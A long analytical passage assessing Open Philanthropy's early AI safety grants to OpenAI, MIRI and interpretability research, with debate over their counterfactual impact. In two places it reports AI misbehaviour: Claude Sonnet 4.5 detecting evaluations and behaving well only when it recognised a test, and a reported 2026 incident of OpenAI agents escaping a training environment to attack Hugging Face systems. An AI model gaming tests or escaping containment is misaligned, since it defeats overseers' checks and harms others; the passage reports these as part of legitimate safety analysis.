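- May 2026: Musk lost a lawsuit in which he accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims.
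- September 2026: Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The restructuring agreement with California's attorney general is a simpler explanation for Christiano's appointment than a belated benefit of the grant, although he was one of the advisers whose ties Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017. The agreement gave the foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, the foundation met that deadline with about six weeks to spare.

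Christiano's new position also carries less power than some coverage implied. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. He does have a seat on the foundation's safety committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI.

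### What Karnofsky has said since

People who argue about this grant often mix up three questions: whether it was wise given what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017, whether Karnofsky and his successor used the board seat well, and whether the grant left the world better off. Karnofsky's best-known answer, from a podcast in January 2023, is partly about each.

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked Karnofsky about the risk that some of his grants had done harm, and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the matter "highly debatable". He agreed that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also considered the grant separately from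 OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

Karnofsky's ranking of the grant is garbled, even in the official transcript. He says he doesn't "look back on that grant as one of the better grants we've made", and then adds "not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that the grant was one of the better ones, with the "don't" as a slip or a transcription error, or that it was neither. He isn't admitting failure on either reading. The first fits the context better, since he had just called the role in early decisions important, and he then turned, with the words "But certainly", to grants that had not worked out.

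Karnofsky gave this answer ten months before the board crisis, so it doesn't reflect his view of the crisis. He also had reasons to defend the grant, since he had recommended it and held the board seat. His wife was the president of a competing company.

By July 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether events had disillusioned Karnofsky about using unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's, to restrain AI companies. He said he was "less positive on it than I was". Five years earlier, he said, few things he could do about AI had seemed solid, and governance had looked hard to reverse. He had since come to see that such structures can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash, though he didn't think they were useless.

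This is the clearest sign that Karnofsky learned something from cases like OpenAI. But it concerns a type of bet, and he didn't say the 2017 grant was a mistake. Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, possibly hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and said people shouldn't trust him in general.

### Was the grant wise in 2017?

Stephen Fowler argued online in 2024 that the grant was a bad decision when it was made. Fowler, who said he had no knowledge of Open Philanthropy's internal workings, thought that OpenAI's neglect of safety was the default outcome, because companies and people rarely turn down huge profits and power. He wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision in which Karnofsky and Christiano had played a part. When challenged, he agreed that he considered the grant so obviously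 bad from the start that people should lose confidence in everyone who made it.

Fowler gave several reasons:

- The board had proved unable to remove Altman.
- The connection allowed OpenAI to appear safer than it was.
- The relationship seemed to have led people to take jobs at OpenAI.
- The money went directly to an organization that was trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do most of the mental work that people can do.

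He also roughly estimated that the $30 million could instead have supported an organization the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about a decade at its 2017 costs, or about four years at its 2020 costs.

Buck Shlegeris replied that evidence against OpenAI doesn't show that the grant was bad. Open Philanthropy had paid for a partnership, and its case for the grant didn't depend on speeding OpenAI up. Shlegeris also objected to using the board crisis as evidence. When the directors fired Altman, prices on prediction markets (sites where people bet on future events) implied a plausible chance that he would stay out. If he had, Fowler would hardly have called the effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler said this changed his view slightly, but that Open Philanthropy had known much more about OpenAI than the average bettor.

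Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy has funded, so he has a stake in the question. His point about the crisis is still right, because a bad outcome in a close contest in 2023 doesn't make a 2017 decision worse. But the betting odds of November 2023 are also poor evidence for the grant, because they don't show what a funder should have expected six years earlier.

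Fowler's argument about profits is weaker because OpenAI was a nonprofit without investors when Open Philanthropy made the grant. But OpenAI writes in *The truth Elon left out* that its founders became concerned in 2017 that building artificial general intelligence would take more money than a nonprofit could raise from donors, and that they discussed creating a for-profit arm. Open Philanthropy may not have known this in March, but it could still have asked what would happen to its influence once OpenAI needed more money than donors could give.

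Another participant suggested checking whether people had made Fowler's claim about the default outcome at the time, which is a good test of it. Hoffman objected in 2017, but his concerns were racing, openness and diverted attention. He did not predict that the desire for profit would overpower the nonprofit's board, which is the core of Fowler's case.

Better criticisms of the grant don't depend on later events. In a 2023 discussion, one critic complained that Open Philanthropy's case for the grant never mentioned the danger of speeding up AI. If that is right, Open Philanthropy left the most important published objection unanswered. It also relied on advisers who worked for OpenAI. These are flaws in how Open Philanthropy made and explained the decision, and it could have fixed them in 2017.

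The grant could still have been a reasonable bet. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* name only five directors for 2017: Musk, Altman, Karnofsky, the chief technology officer Greg Brockman and the chief operating officer. One of five board seats at a laboratory that might build the most dangerous technology in history could be worth $30 million even if it had only a small chance of changing anything. Whether it was depends on how much the money would also speed OpenAI up.

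### How much difference the money made

Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied the money, said in an online discussion that there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, though the first donors might have given more instead. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped AI up.

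The person Moskovitz was talking to wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had other sources of money. Moskovitz said that a seat was a normal thing to offer a major early backer, and that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy in without any sign of needing the money. His first-hand account is useful, but it may be biased because he would not like to have accelerated a technology he considers dangerous.

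OpenAI reported total expenses of $28.7 million in its 2017 tax filing. If the grant was paid in equal parts of $10 million a year, it covered about a third of OpenAI's work in the grant's first year. Open Philanthropy's critics have quoted a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2017, said to be a quarter of its expenses, which implies a higher total of about $32 million.

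| Year | Contributions to OpenAI | Expenses | $10 million as a share of expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | no grant yet | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 35% | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 19% | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | not meaningful, as the work had moved to the for-profit arm | $30.8 million |

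Without the grant, OpenAI would have had to spend less or find the money elsewhere. Otherwise, it would have been about $2.9 million in the red at the end of 2017 and about $17.8 million at the end of 2018.

According to ProPublica, OpenAI received $130.5 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, and the grant would be 23% of that. Moskovitz mentioned that OpenAI's original funders had offered up to $1 billion, which in theory it could have drawn on. The grant was only 3% of that sum, but the 23% is a better measure of how much it mattered to OpenAI's budget, because contributions over those years came to only 13% of the pledge.

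It doesn't measure counterfactual impact, because other donors might have filled the gap, and some had enough money to do so. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* lists a $16.0 million gift in 2017 from YC Org, a nonprofit, which is more than one year of Open Philanthropy's grant. Musk gave $38 million over OpenAI's first years, according to KTVU.

Assuming that nobody would have replaced any of the money gives an upper limit on the delay. Thirty million dollars would cover about 13 months of OpenAI's spending at its 2017 rate, or seven months at its 2018 rate. If others had replaced 90% of it, the remaining $3 million would cover about three weeks at the 2018 rate. AI as a whole would have been delayed less, because other laboratories would have continued their work. If each day of delay at OpenAI held the whole field back by a tenth of a day, a three-week delay there would have held the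 field back by about two days.

Moskovitz's critic thought that this kind of reasoning makes research look too predictable. The critic compared OpenAI's work to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a spectacular success that would attract investors. The chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 draws and 73% with 130. On these made-up odds, adding $30 million to the other $100 million or so would raise OpenAI's chance of success by ten percentage points. With $1 billion available, the extra draws would make almost no difference. Moskovitz rejected the analogy because he had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI research company, and had seen investors put in money on the strength of a good story and smaller milestones.

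Who would have replaced Open Philanthropy as a donor also matters. Musk was an obvious candidate, and he wanted control. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, he testified at the trial that he had at first sought a majority stake in OpenAI and four of its seven board seats, and that he expected his share to shrink as others invested. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* dates these talks to 2017, the year of the grant. Without Open Philanthropy's money, OpenAI's other founders might have been under more pressure to accept his terms, though nobody knows whether accepting them would have made OpenAI safer.

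Moskovitz's own counterfactual is ambiguous too. If OpenAI would have created its for-profit arm sooner without the grant, then the grant delayed its turn to investors, which anyone who blames commercial pressure for the race should count as a benefit. But the grant also kept OpenAI's research going until it had something to show those investors.

### A slightly faster race for a safer OpenAI

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood Research, has made the strongest public claim for the grant. In the 2023 discussion he called it "quite likely the best grant that OpenPhil has made" in terms of counterfactual impact. He thought the seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI, and that this had led to good results such as more emphasis on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

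A skeptic answered that even a 0.001% contribution to speeding up the race could make the grant harmful overall. Greenblatt replied that it would be an amazingly good deal if the grant sped up the race by 0.001% but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. He added that the answer depended heavily on the exact numbers, and that the true speed-up was probably much more than 0.001%. The skeptic's instinct was that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of the extra 5% focus, though a decent counterargument could change that.

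If dangerous AI was 20 years away in 2017, a speed-up of 0.001% would bring it forward by less than two hours, and a speed-up of 0.1% by about a week.

A simple model can then compare the harm of speeding up AI with the benefit of more safety work at OpenAI. Suppose that only the total amount of safety work done before dangerous AI arrives matters, and that OpenAI would do a fifth of it. A 1% speed-up leaves everyone with 1% less time to work. If OpenAI works 5% harder on safety for the entire 20 years, the total rises by 1% (a fifth of 5%), which would offset a 1% speed-up, or 73 days. If the extra effort lasts for only part of the period, the benefit shrinks in proportion.

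| How long OpenAI's extra 5% lasts | Increase in total safety work | Speed-up at which the trade breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1% | 73 days |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 37 days |
| 2 years | 0.1% | 7 days |
| 6 months | 0.025% | 2 days |

The trade is good in every row at Greenblatt's figure of 0.001%, but at the skeptic's 0.1% it is good only if the extra focus lasts more than two years. So if the grant did make OpenAI 5% more focused on safety, whether the trade was good depends mostly on how long that focus lasted.

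Greenblatt also thought that the grant mattered less for its money than as an implicit endorsement, which encouraged people from effective altruism to work at OpenAI. He estimated that people motivated by effective altruism had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but said that the grant wasn't responsible for most of them working at OpenAI. If it was responsible for 5% of the effect, it brought AI forward by nine to 55 days. By the model above, OpenAI's extra focus on safety would have to last between two and a half and 15 years to make up for that.

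The model leaves out the safety work that these same employees did, and Greenblatt guessed that their presence at OpenAI was probably good overall. It also treats all safety work as equally useful. But it shows why the grant can't be judged by its dollar cost alone, which Greenblatt called "quite cheap". Most of the possible harm came from people and reputation, which aren't in the grant's budget.

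A possible sign that the focus on safety lasted is OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought this promise meant the grant had already been worthwhile. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, spread over four years. He noted that the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 300-fold by 2027, making 20% of the 2023 amount less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount.

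The team that was supposed to use this computing power did not last either. It was one of four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Some of their members may have gone on to do the same work elsewhere in the company. Even so, this record gives little reason to assume that a change of focus lasted for 15 years, and nobody has shown that the grant caused the promise.

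### Was the seat well used?

Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" on the board and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. He wasn't sure what he could legally share, and thought it hard in general to show what difference one director makes. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes that she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders can't check these accounts, so they can't tell whether Open Philanthropy has successes it can't discuss or none at all.

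One criticism is that Karnofsky knew too little about how OpenAI treated its staff. When somebody brought up non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI with him in 2022, the year after he left the board, he replied that he didn't know whether the company used them and hadn't signed one. A critic wrote in 2024 that Karnofsky could have asked his contacts there, or the director who had replaced him. This seems a serious gap in his knowledge, since he had spent four years on the board to promote good governance. The agreements also make the record less reliable, because former employees who saw the board at work may have promised not to criticize the company.

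Others think the mistake was failing to protect the seat. One participant in the argument over Fowler's post was surprised that people had given so little priority to keeping it. This person thought that about half the board cared about AI safety at the start of 2023 and that none of those directors remained a year later. Karnofsky told Patel that the grant had secured a seat for Open Philanthropy "for a few years", so the funder never had a permanent right to one. Its share of the votes also fell as the board grew from five directors in the 2017 filing to nine by 2022.

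But departures had reduced the board to six by November 2023, so a majority took four votes, and the four members who dismissed Altman needed Toner's. If Toner was in some sense Karnofsky's successor, the grant helped put someone on the board whose vote was decisive six years later. The connection is loose, because it is only speculation that Karnofsky endorsed her, and she didn't represent Open Philanthropy.

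Evidence from Musk's lawsuit has made Altman's dismissal look less like the project of a few outsiders. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, confirms that he sent a 52-page memo to the board's independent directors. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. It also reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

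Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Musk's lawyers used statements like these, along with testimony from Toner, to attack Altman's credibility. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI has described the lawsuit as an attempt to undermine a competitor. Still, the memo suggests that independent directors were useful because they gave a worried insider somewhere to take his concerns.

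By 2023 OpenAI depended on its investors and on employees who could leave together, so the directors' legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave them much less power than it had in 2017. On November 18, the day after they dismissed him, one observer still thought the board seat that came with the grant looked like "a good bet", but worried that Altman would return and remove the safety-focused directors, which he did.

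There is too little public evidence to judge whether Karnofsky used the board seat well before 2021. Evidence from 2023 indicates that the directors had reasons to act and that their attempt failed badly. An annual review, even with the confidential parts removed, would have made the earlier period easier to judge, and might have led someone to notice that the seat was losing its power.

### Was the outcome good?

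Anyone who hoped in 2017 that OpenAI would become a cautious laboratory under nonprofit control has reason to be disappointed. *OpenAI Report Card* finds that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and argues that these nine have a conflict between the charity's mission and investors' interests. It also describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The review comes from committed critics, who have lobbied California's attorney general for stricter oversight. But Christiano, who now sits on the foundation's board, is also worried. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

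Most of what happened at OpenAI would probably have happened without the grant. A critic who calls the grant harmful has to show that it made OpenAI faster or more reckless than it would otherwise have been, or that the money would have done more good elsewhere. To defend the grant, someone has to show that Karnofsky's presence on the board left OpenAI more careful than it would have been without him, even after everything that went wrong. The public evidence is too limited to support either case, because most of the relevant facts concern private board conversations between 2017 and 2021.

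Karnofsky doubts that anyone can be confident about such questions. He told Wiblin that people who try to improve the long-run future through AI have only a slightly better than 50% chance of helping, and that he has to live with the possibility that his own overall impact is negative. If he is right, Open Philanthropy could have conducted every review it promised and still not known whether the grant had helped, though the reviews could have shown whether OpenAI took his advice.

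This uncertainty affects any attempt to score the early grants by how well the money was spent. Open Philanthropy's other large AI safety grants from 2015 to 2017, to the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, total about $11 million. The OpenAI grant makes up nearly three-quarters of the combined total, so a score weighted by dollars would depend mainly on whether the scorer counted that grant as a success.

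## Early grants to AI safety research groups

Research grants leave a fuller public record than the dispute over OpenAI, which depends on private boardroom conversations. Research groups publish papers, funders ask experts to review them, and both have to justify the funding when it comes up for renewal. The best-documented early grants are those made through the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and those to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and interpretability research. MIRI has the fullest record of these, because experts reviewed its work before it received the large grants and it later said publicly that its main project had failed.

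### Papers and academic standing

In the first half of 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk was funding a $10 million program, and the institute planned to give out about $6 million in the first round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy, which worked closely with the institute as it assessed the proposals, added $1.2 million.

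The most favorable verdict comes from the Future of Life Institute, which made the grants. Its president wrote in the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) that the institute had helped the movement for beneficial AI go mainstream and had awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, which had "already published scores of scientific papers". That is about $190,000 a team, and scores of papers is a respectable output so soon after the grants. But academics publish papers whoever funds them, so we can't tell from the count how much of this work would have happened without the grants, or whether any of it made AI safer.

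It also doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy's grant was a good one, because the program would have gone ahead without it. Open Philanthropy added roughly the amount by which the first round grew, from a planned $6 million to $7.1 million. Its money was a sixth of the total, so it probably paid for the last six or so teams selected. A fair review of the grant would look at what those teams produced.

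Open Philanthropy mattered more to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which it helped launch with $5.6 million in 2016. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and a center at Berkeley could give the field some of the academic standing it lacked. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites David Krueger, whose Cambridge lab the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2021, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

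Academics now take AI safety more seriously, but *The perils of AI safety's insularity* links this to transformative AI becoming a mainstream idea, and ChatGPT has probably done more for that than any university center. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 at about twice the original amount, which suggests it was satisfied, but the people renewing a grant usually have a stake in the first decision.

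### MIRI's bad review and growing grants

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. By 2016 its main research program was Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how a highly reliable reasoning machine could work. One research problem in the program was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, so in 2016 it asked the group for five of its best recent results. Four of the funder's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisers for each. Christiano had worked with MIRI before, which is one reason the funder asked for recent results. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program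 officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

The reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one clear exception. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

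MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the review couldn't distinguish good work from bad. Open Philanthropy knew of the prediction but saw no compelling alternative.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, though it acknowledged that one could argue for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year. Many of its reasons for giving had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been one of the first groups to describe the alignment problem in detail, it might draw more technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its assessment could be wrong, because Christiano, the adviser who had worked on these questions longest, tended to be the most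 optimistic about MIRI.

Later that year, in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, MIRI listed Dewey and Nick Beckstead, the grant's main investigator, among people who had endorsed it as a good place to donate. So people who doubted MIRI's research could still think the organization deserved money.

In October 2017, sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* gives as a main reason one very positive review by a leading machine learning researcher of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2016, MIRI thought this result was more impressive than its older work but hadn't written it up yet, so two people reviewed it from a presentation.

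One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence that research is valuable if the funder keeps asking people until it finds one. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of loving worthless work, a funder that asks ten reviewers has a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy answered that this reviewer was unusually well qualified, and that it had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited. It remained skeptical on balance and concluded only that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which can be enough for a funder seeking a few very large successes.

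| Year of grant | Average support per year | Share of MIRI's budget | Main reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | about a quarter | to show support without a full endorsement |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | about half (the funder's target) | the review of logical induction |
| 2020 | $4.38 million, including part of a 2019 grant | about 60% | the combined judgments of a committee |

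MIRI (2020) announced the 2020 grant, $7.7 million over two years, as its largest to date. About $1.5 million of it came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, but that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount.

Open Philanthropy's annual support grew almost ninefold in four years, although its published view of the research had changed little since 2017. Some of the growth came because it was making more AI grants by then and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. But these documents don't show what evidence would have led the committee to choose a smaller amount.

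### MIRI's account of what went wrong

Eight months after the largest grant, MIRI announced in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that its main research project had "largely failed". The project came from new lines of work that MIRI had started in 2017 and mostly kept private, not from the research that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read. Nate Soares, the executive director, had hoped to find a basis for building safe AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments that trains today's models. By late 2020, neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus.

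Soares wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and a funder would learn something different from each. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, Open Philanthropy should have looked harder at its management. If the theory was flawed, outside experts might have found the flaw sooner, but MIRI's secrecy prevented that. If the problem was too hard, the loss may have been a normal part of funding ambitious research.

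The advisers' warning about deep learning now looks right. Deep learning produced today's leading AI systems, and MIRI's failed project tried to do without deep learning's central method. But that project's failure doesn't confirm the reviewers' low opinion of Agent Foundations, which MIRI continued to work on. In 2020 its researchers published Cartesian frames, a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents, and work on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

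In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk at the time". He wrote that a later research push was "absolutely the right bet" but had resulted in essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020 and 2021, though he probably meant the project that began in 2017. He stressed that these were his own opinions.

A commenter asked which projects had been big successes, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been justified by what it knew when it started them. Sabien replied that MIRI's staff seemed "pretty calibrated" when they estimated a project's chance of working. This would be useful evidence if MIRI had published the forecasts, but he didn't give any.

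MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than they expected. Someone who thinks those warnings are valuable could count them as a later benefit of the early grants, which helped keep MIRI going. Open Philanthropy had argued in 2016 that MIRI might do good in ways that were hard to predict. But almost any grant could be defended this way if the organization survives long enough to do something else.

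### Interpretability before and after the results

Early funding for interpretability, the study of AI models' inner workings, is hard to judge because there was no single founding grant and AI companies did much of the work. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic interpretability program, based on what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field. Companies also have commercial reasons to understand their models, so some of this research would have happened without philanthropists.

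In *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, Christiano saw a modest chance that interpretability would pay off by revealing a serious problem in a trained model, leading people to change course and survive. The approach became popular, and was among the favorites of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).

Interpretability research also had critics before the most important results came in. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that there is probably a better way to do almost anything people want to use interpretability for. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, replying that this was the wrong way to reason about new science because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Ngo's point is fair about science in general, but it could be used to defend any research program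 equally well.

The best evidence for interpretability so far comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model seemed to behave very well in alignment tests, but had really become better at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern and reran the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

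This is close to what Christiano had hoped for. It is also evidence against Charbel-Raphaël's claim, since the ordinary tests had stopped working and examining the model's internals partly repaired them. But a company has to act on what it finds, and the result doesn't show that this one changed its plans. Subtracting a pattern is one of the simplest techniques in the field, so the result also doesn't show that the much more ambitious attempt to explain whole models was worth what it cost.

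That attempt has had less success. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers were "confused and miserable" again in 2024 and 2025, after methods that worked on artificially simple models ran into trouble. In comments on his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano doubted that any current approach could fully explain even the AlgZoo models, a collection of very small networks. One of them has 432 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest AI models have trillions. Another commenter claimed to have explained the AlgZoo models exactly, but had not made the code public.

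Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to the difficulties by changing how his team works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes using objective tasks to find out "whether my research has produced any value whatsoever", because researchers can easily fool themselves. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues instead that the attempt at full understanding has made a lot of progress and should keep its goal but adopt stricter measures of success. It concedes that researchers have little incentive to adopt them, since the resulting papers would look no more impressive than the old ones.

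Others in the field see clear progress. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was "rising fast", although researchers were used to skepticism. He was writing for a meeting organized by Anthropic and Goodfire, two companies that do interpretability research. Potts and Amodei are well placed to know the results, but both also have reasons to hope the field does well.

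### Why experts disagree about the same results

In a 2026 discussion, people agreed on most of these facts but disagreed about whether the research was a good bet. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun, an interpretability researcher, praised people who had taken risks on ambitious AI safety research that had not worked out. He listed agent foundations and some interpretability work as ambitious research with high expected value.

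Buck Shlegeris thought interpretability research had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done more useful work instead, but he thought the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was worth doing given what was known beforehand. His own group, Redwood Research, competes with interpretability groups for people and money. Redwood used to do interpretability research too, and Charbel-Raphaël suspected that it stopped because other methods worked better.

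Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) notes its reputation for unusually abstract work. ARC wants to find mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, then use those explanations to train safer networks. It has not found such explanations even for the simplest networks, while interpretability research has already helped to test a leading model.

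The combination makes more sense if we judge each bet by what it offered at the start. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk to 19.6%. If all of that benefit came from the 10% of cases where ARC achieves those goals, success would cut the risk to 16%. On these numbers, someone could support ARC while expecting it to fail. However, Christiano runs ARC and was recruiting for it when he published them.

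Shlegeris's view of interpretability depends on what its researchers would have done otherwise. Suppose that each does one unit of good, but would have done 1.5 units in another area of AI safety. If all of them would have worked in those other areas, the field's existence has reduced the good done by half a unit per researcher. If half would have done so and the rest would have left AI safety, it has increased the good done by a quarter of a unit per researcher. The net effect is negative if more than two-thirds would have worked in other areas of AI safety.

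Nobody knows this fraction, but there is reason to think it is well below 100%. A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* thinks the field is popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while most research that could help with superhuman AI is "utterly soul grinding". Some people attracted by quick feedback might not have lasted long in that kind of work. But the same commenter often argues that the field favors easier problems and neglects harder ones, which supports Shlegeris's view.

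Judgments of this work also depend on views of the risk. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases, he thinks poor implementation could still lead to disaster, so better tests like those of Sonnet 4.5 might make a big difference. MIRI's leaders think most of the field is avoiding the core difficulties, so they would have reason to see such tests as a minor result.

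A commenter on Christiano's post went further, arguing that no alignment technique now in use has a real chance of working on much more powerful systems. The commenter's evidence was that recent cybersecurity incidents seemed to have happened at similar rates with all models, although companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that he thought such techniques were more likely to help than the commenter did. More incidents might bring their views closer, but they mainly disagree about systems that don't exist yet.

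People also use different standards for success, such as producing breakthroughs or avoiding harm. An outsider commenting on *The AI people have been right a lot* couldn't name a particular breakthrough by MIRI or Redwood. In a discussion of *What just happened?*, a commenter wrote that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment at least hadn't made the world much worse, whereas some writers the commenter admired thought that Open Philanthropy, which also funded MIRI, had done so by funding OpenAI.

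### Could anyone have fixed the verdict in advance?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would reassess MIRI in two years, and that renewing its grant would probably require at least one of three things: a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from a new agenda focused on machine learning, or a new positive impact "along some other dimension". The last condition is so broad that it is hard to fail. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant after about one year, and MIRI's main effort from 2017 was neither the research that the reviewers had read nor the machine learning agenda.

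The funder could have set a stricter test in 2016 by naming five leading researchers and requiring at least three of them to rate MIRI's next results highly. This would have kept the funder from relying too much on one enthusiast, though MIRI would have objected that busy outsiders can't judge such work.

Supporters and skeptics of interpretability could have bet in 2023 on whether, by the end of 2025, someone would look inside a leading model and find a serious problem that ordinary tests had missed. The supporters would have won because of the Sonnet 4.5 result. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* similarly argued that a field is healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways.

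Christiano has partly done this with ARC. He calls its plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as the process that trains the models. A funder could set a date for meeting this standard and ask someone outside ARC to judge whether ARC had met it.

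A drawback of tests like these is that they favor research that produces measurable results soon. Braun thinks ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they usually lack good short-term milestones, and a funder that insisted on milestones might never have supported ARC. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a similar worry about work such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026. If research on the inner workings of models always has to beat simpler methods on a practical task, the work that continues may not be the work that produces the most understanding.

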